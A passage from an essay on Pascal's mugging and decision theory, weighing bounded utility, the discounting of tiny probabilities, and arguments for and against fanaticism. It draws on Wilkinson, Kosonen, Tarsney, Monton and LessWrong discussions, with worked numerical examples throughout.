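With B at 10^20, you stand to lose about 10^−7 units in expectation by refusing, so you keep your five dollars. But suppose he tears open the sky, again with a likelihood ratio of a billion. The probability of M rises to 10^−18. Leaving out the tempter, T, paying is now worth

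10^−18 × 10^20 − 5 = 95 units.

The mugger can change your decision by giving you evidence, but not by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky's Muggle wouldn't let the mugger's evidence change the decision.

The limit also makes it less important whether m or k is larger. When both are near 10^−30, it doesn't matter which of the two beings has the shorter description, because a difference smaller than 5 × 10^−20 can't justify giving up five dollars. The limit solves De Blanc's problem too, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no utility is larger than the limit, so every expected utility is a definite number.

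Another argument for bounded utility, independent of muggers, comes from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which people often use to justify maximizing expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that these axioms imply a limit on utility. One of them, Continuity, says that if you prefer a game to five units and five units to nothing, you would rather have the five units than some small enough chance of playing the game. The St. Petersburg game violates this, because even one chance in 10^100 of playing it has infinite expected utility. If such games are among your options, you can't satisfy the axioms with unbounded utility, and Bostrom's Pascal needs some other reason to act on his expected utility calculations.

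*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, also appeals to introspection. When its author tries to imagine a perfect world, each improvement seems to matter less than the last, as if there were an optimum to approach. Someone who cared only about paper clips wouldn't experience this, since she could always add more of them. One reader wondered whether the feeling just comes from people getting used to pleasures. Another pointed out that approaching the maximum would mean caring less and less about each new thing, and called this "utility death".

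It is also hard to say where the limit is. In the running example, any B above about 5 × 10^27 lets the mugger win. A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that the bounds are arbitrary and that wide ones don't stop the mugging. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds that a low limit looks like a failure to care about large numbers of people, while a limit near 3^^^^3 is in practice the same as no limit. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* itself puts the limit far, but not wildly, above anything humanity can hope for.

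You could instead infer the limit from your choices. If you maximize expected utility and wouldn't give up five units of utility for a 10^−27 chance of anything, then your utility can't exceed about 5 × 10^27 units. This is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the refusal is a mistake.

### What the limit costs

With a limit on utility, you can still prefer more to less when you are certain of what you will get, such as saving 1,000,001 lives over saving a million lives and finding a dollar. But the limit changes how you gamble, most of all when you are close to the maximum.

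Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, objects that the ranking of two gambles shouldn't change if you multiply all their payoffs by the same number. He compares one unit of value for certain with a 90% chance of two. The agent with a utility of x/(x + 1,000) prefers the gamble when the units are single years:

1/1,001 ≈ 0.0010, compared with 0.9 × 2/1,002 ≈ 0.0018.

But if each payoff is 10,000 times larger, she prefers the certain outcome:

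10,000/11,000 ≈ 0.91, compared with 0.9 × 20,000/21,000 ≈ 0.86.

This is reasonable for someone who enjoys her later years less. It is harder to defend when the payoff is counted in other people's lives, because the ten-thousandth person has as much to lose as the first.

A related problem is that your decisions can depend on events you can't affect. Suppose the same formula applies to all the happiness in history, with x in billions of happy years. You can add 100 billion years for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 220 billion. If people in the past had 50 billion happy years in total, the certain option has slightly higher expected utility (0.1304 to 0.1301). If they had 500 billion, the gamble does (0.3760 to 0.3750). You would therefore have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were to decide what to do for future people. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and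 Wilkinson raises it against bounded utility.

Kosonen shows that a limit can also favor options that are better for nobody and worse for some people, if you otherwise judge outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being. Say that a coin toss will give Ann and Bob 3,000 happy years each on heads and nothing on tails. The alternative gives 2,000 years to Ann alone on heads and to Bob alone on tails. The first option is worth 1,500 years to each of them in expectation and the second only 1,000. But an agent who applies x/(x + 1,000) to their total years prefers the second:

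0.5 × 6,000/7,000 ≈ 0.43, compared with 2,000/3,000 ≈ 0.67.

She is protecting the total against a bad toss, although both of the people concerned would do better, in expectation, if she didn't.

A mugger can even exploit the limit, if his victim isn't sure how close to it she is. Take an egoist who remembers 10^17 happy years. Another 1,000 years would add only about 10^−28 to her utility. A stranger tells her that her memories are false and she has only just come into existence, in which case 1,000 years would add 0.5. He asks her to give up her next 1,000 years if her memories are real, and promises her 1,000 years if they are false. If she gives his story a probability of 10^−27, the offer is worth

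10^−27 × 0.5 − 10^−28 = 4 × 10^−28,

so she accepts it. Her utility is bounded, but an extremely improbable story still decides what she does.

She could leave out the years she has already lived, since she can't change them, and count only what each choice adds. *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* suggests that this may cause another problem. Such an agent might buy a hundred lottery tickets one at a time for a penny each, ignoring those she already has. If someone then offers a dollar for all of them, she may sell because their total value is limited, and end up where she began.

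A limit on gains alone wouldn't help against Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens a loss. In the comments on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a post of October 2025 by the LessWrong user MattAlexander, one reader recommends the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. It never stakes a larger fraction of your wealth than the probability of winning, so at 10^−27 the mugger's promise gets practically nothing. Another reader replies with a jealous god who demands $90,000 of your $100,000 and threatens to take all but a googolplexth of it if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he means it. The Kelly criterion works with the logarithm of wealth. In powers of ten, paying lowers the logarithm by 1, while refusing lowers it by

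10^−12 × 10^100 = 10^88

on average. You should therefore hand over the $90,000. Logarithms have no lower limit, so the god can make his threat as effective as he likes.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, whose problem led to the St. Petersburg game, wrote in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. In the running example, you drop M, K and T from the table, so paying is worth −5 and you don't need to show that the mugger and the counter-mugger cancel out.

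One of Monton's arguments is that you only live once. If you take the same bet often enough, your average winnings will almost certainly be close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough for this to apply to the mugger's offer. Sotala considers an offer of 10^100 happy lives that has one chance in 10^21 of being genuine, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*. If you accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, you would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none of them was genuine would be 0.999999999998.

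Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different people, and if they all accept such bets, some will eventually pay off. At a probability of 10^−27, though, that would take around 10^27 muggings, and if there is nothing outside the Matrix, every payment would be wasted.

A rule for ignoring small probabilities needs a threshold. Sotala suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect the event to happen less than once in your lifetime, given how often you face the risk. He admits that this threshold is probably too high, since it would mean not wearing a seat belt. A commenter adds that if you live for 80 years, you would devote yourself to preventing a catastrophe that comes every 79.99 years and ignore one that comes every 80.01. The same commenter offers to run an Inverse Lottery for people who follow the rule. Of 10,000 ticket holders, one has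 to pay $20,000 and the others receive $1 each, so the organizer makes $10,001. Anyone who ignores a one-in-10,000 chance would take a ticket, because they would consider only the dollar.

A lower threshold avoids these cases, but whether a risk falls below it can still depend on the period used to describe the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* considers a risk of 1 in 100 per century. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the risk is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a billion, you would take the risk seriously if it were described by the century but ignore it if it were described by the minute.

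You can split a risk by its outcomes as well. Suppose an unhealthy diet gives you a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. If your threshold is above one in a million, you ignore every disease, even though you have about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Splitting can also undo the work of the counter-muggers. Suppose that, after some impressive evidence, m is 1.1 × 10^−15, while k and t are both 0.6 × 10^−15. Paying is then more likely to cause the loss than to prevent it. At a stake of 10^30, its net value is

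(1.1 − 0.6 − 0.6) × 10^−15 × 10^30 − 5 ≈ −10^14 units.

With a threshold of 10^−15, you ignore K and T but keep M, so paying appears to be worth about 1.1 × 10^15 units. You pay the mugger because you ignore small probabilities, whereas an ordinary expected utility maximizer would have refused.

It helps to add up similar possibilities before applying the threshold. Kosonen examines several versions of the rule, including Tail Discounting, which ignores the extreme ends of the range of outcomes instead of removing possibilities one at a time. Tail Discounting solves the million diseases case and would restore K and T in the last example. It doesn't solve the minutes case if you make a new decision every minute, because each decision then carries only a tiny risk.

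### Crossing the threshold

A threshold also makes some evidence far too important. After the mugger tears the sky, M is at 10^−18, and with a threshold of 10^−15 you still refuse. Suppose he then does something that is 2,000 times as likely if he is telling the truth as if he isn't. M rises to 2 × 10^−15, and at a stake of 10^30 the value of paying jumps from −5 to about 2 × 10^15 units. From then on he can justify any demand by naming a larger number. With a limit of 10^20, the same evidence would make paying worth about 200,000 units, and nothing he said could increase that.

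Wilkinson raises a similar objection to any view on which no payoff, however large, can make up for a probability just below the threshold. Suppose one ticket gives you an astronomical payoff with a probability just under the threshold, and another gives you almost nothing with a probability just over it. On such a view, you would have to prefer the second ticket. You would also have to know your probabilities with unlimited precision to tell whether a ticket was above or below the threshold.

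Kosonen argues, with her Independence Money Pump, that someone can make money out of these jumps. In one version, with a threshold of one in a billion, you have a ticket that gives you a 1.5 in a billion chance of 10^20 units if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, your chance of the prize is 0.75 in a billion, so you ignore it. A dealer offers to change the ticket so that you get 10 units for certain if the coin lands heads. That is worth 5 units to you now, so you pay him 1 unit for the exchange.

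The coin lands heads. Your old ticket would now have a 1.5 in a billion chance of winning, which is above the threshold and makes it worth 1.5 × 10^11 units. You pay the dealer another unit to change back. You now have your old ticket again, but you are 2 units poorer than if you had never spoken to him. If the coin had landed tails, you would have lost 1 unit for nothing.

You could avoid the pump by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it. But then you would have to turn down the long shot after heads, even though by your own rule it would then be worth 1.5 × 10^11 units. Kosonen considers several such policies and concludes that the pump is a difficult challenge for people who want to ignore small probabilities.

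### The case for fanaticism

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson tries to defend it from weaker assumptions. One of his arguments uses a chain of gambles like the devil's, but he concedes that you could reject one of the trades. He relies more on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

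Considered alone, the mugger's offer doesn't stochastically dominate keeping your money, since you are much more likely to end up five units better off if you refuse. But suppose you care about the total value in the universe and are very unsure how much there already is. Represent that uncertainty by a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with a scale of 5 × 10^27 units. Five extra units then have only about a 3.2 × 10^−28 chance of raising the total above the middle of the curve. Accepting the offer has a 5 × 10^−28 chance of doing so, because it gives a 10^−27 chance of a vast payoff and the total would otherwise be below the middle half the time. Wilkinson shows that if the curve is wide enough, accepting also gives a better chance of exceeding every other level of total value, so stochastic dominance requires you to accept.

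So if you reject fanaticism, you may refuse the long shot when you know what happened in ancient Egypt but have to accept it when you don't, although your choice makes no difference to ancient Egypt. Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. You already know that you would refuse the long shot whatever you discovered in years of research, yet you have to accept it until you do that research. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection, and thinks that accepting fanaticism is less absurd than this.

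Dominance doesn't always rule out refusing. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* reports Christian Tarsney's view that you may turn down a long shot that isn't dominant, with a cutoff that depends on how uncertain you are about everything else. Tarsney has suggested a practical cutoff of around one in a billion, far above the mugger's 10^−27.

K is also missing from Wilkinson's gamble, which can only succeed or do nothing. If paying also has a 10^−30 chance of causing a loss of 10^40 units, then paying makes the very worst totals more likely, and neither option dominates the other. So an unseen counter-mugger a thousand times less probable than the mugger blocks this argument for paying, even though he is too improbable to make the expected values cancel.

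Jeffrey Sanford Russell, who wrote the dialogue between Pascal and Arnauld, objects that the principle behind the Indology argument also counts against fanaticism. The principle is roughly that if you know what you would prefer whatever you learned, you should prefer it already. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain the prize from a separate St. Petersburg game. Whatever amount a fanatic found in the first, she would rather have the second, because she would give up any prize to play again. The principle therefore implies that she should prefer the second envelope before opening either. The same reasoning implies that she should prefer the first, even though the two envelopes offer exactly the same chances of the same prizes.

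Kosonen points out that stochastic dominance and a principle of this kind together imply that fanaticism is false, but that they imply it's true if you add that a fixed background shouldn't affect your choices. The three principles therefore contradict each other, so Wilkinson can't use all of them to support his view.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues differently against the people who refuse, saying that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three modest principles. These are that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that they should respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. Tarsney acknowledges that an argument *for* even a weak form of fanaticism needs considerably stronger assumptions.

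### What it costs to pay

Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell" shows what fanaticism can require. Satan offers to toss a coin. On heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. On tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will make the offer again. He tells Pascal that the coin is so biased that, even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of a single heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal still accepts, because Satan promises a thousand googolplex planets. When the odds turn out to be far worse, Satan raises the number of planets to match. The coin lands on tails, and Pascal tells Satan that accepting was the right choice given what he knew.

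Kosonen uses the story to argue against the claim that maximizing expected utility is the best policy in the long run. In the story, the long run is a billion years of torture, and refusing is almost certain to turn out better.

A fanatic can also lose money for certain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes how, using Vann McGee's result about unbounded utility. Here is a simple version of the idea, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads and a bookmaker offers these bets in advance:

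| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit if the first heads is on toss 1 | 6 units if it is on toss 2 | 1 unit |
| 2 | 7 units if it is on toss 2 | 22 units if it is on toss 3 | 1 unit |
| 3 | 23 units if it is on toss 3 | 62 units if it is on toss 4 | 1 unit |

The series continues this way forever, and each bet is off if the first heads comes on any other toss. An expected utility maximizer wants every bet, but if she takes them all, she always loses exactly 1 unit. For example, if the first heads is on toss 3, she wins 22 from the second bet and loses 23 on the third.

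A limit on utility stops the bookmaker, because the sixtieth bet would have to pay more than 10^20 units. An agent with unbounded utility can answer that nobody will offer her infinitely many bets. If she takes only the first ten, she will probably lose 1 unit, but she has a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 22,526 units, and her expected gain is 10 units. McGee concedes that people make only finitely many choices, but he would still find it surprising if being rational depended on that.
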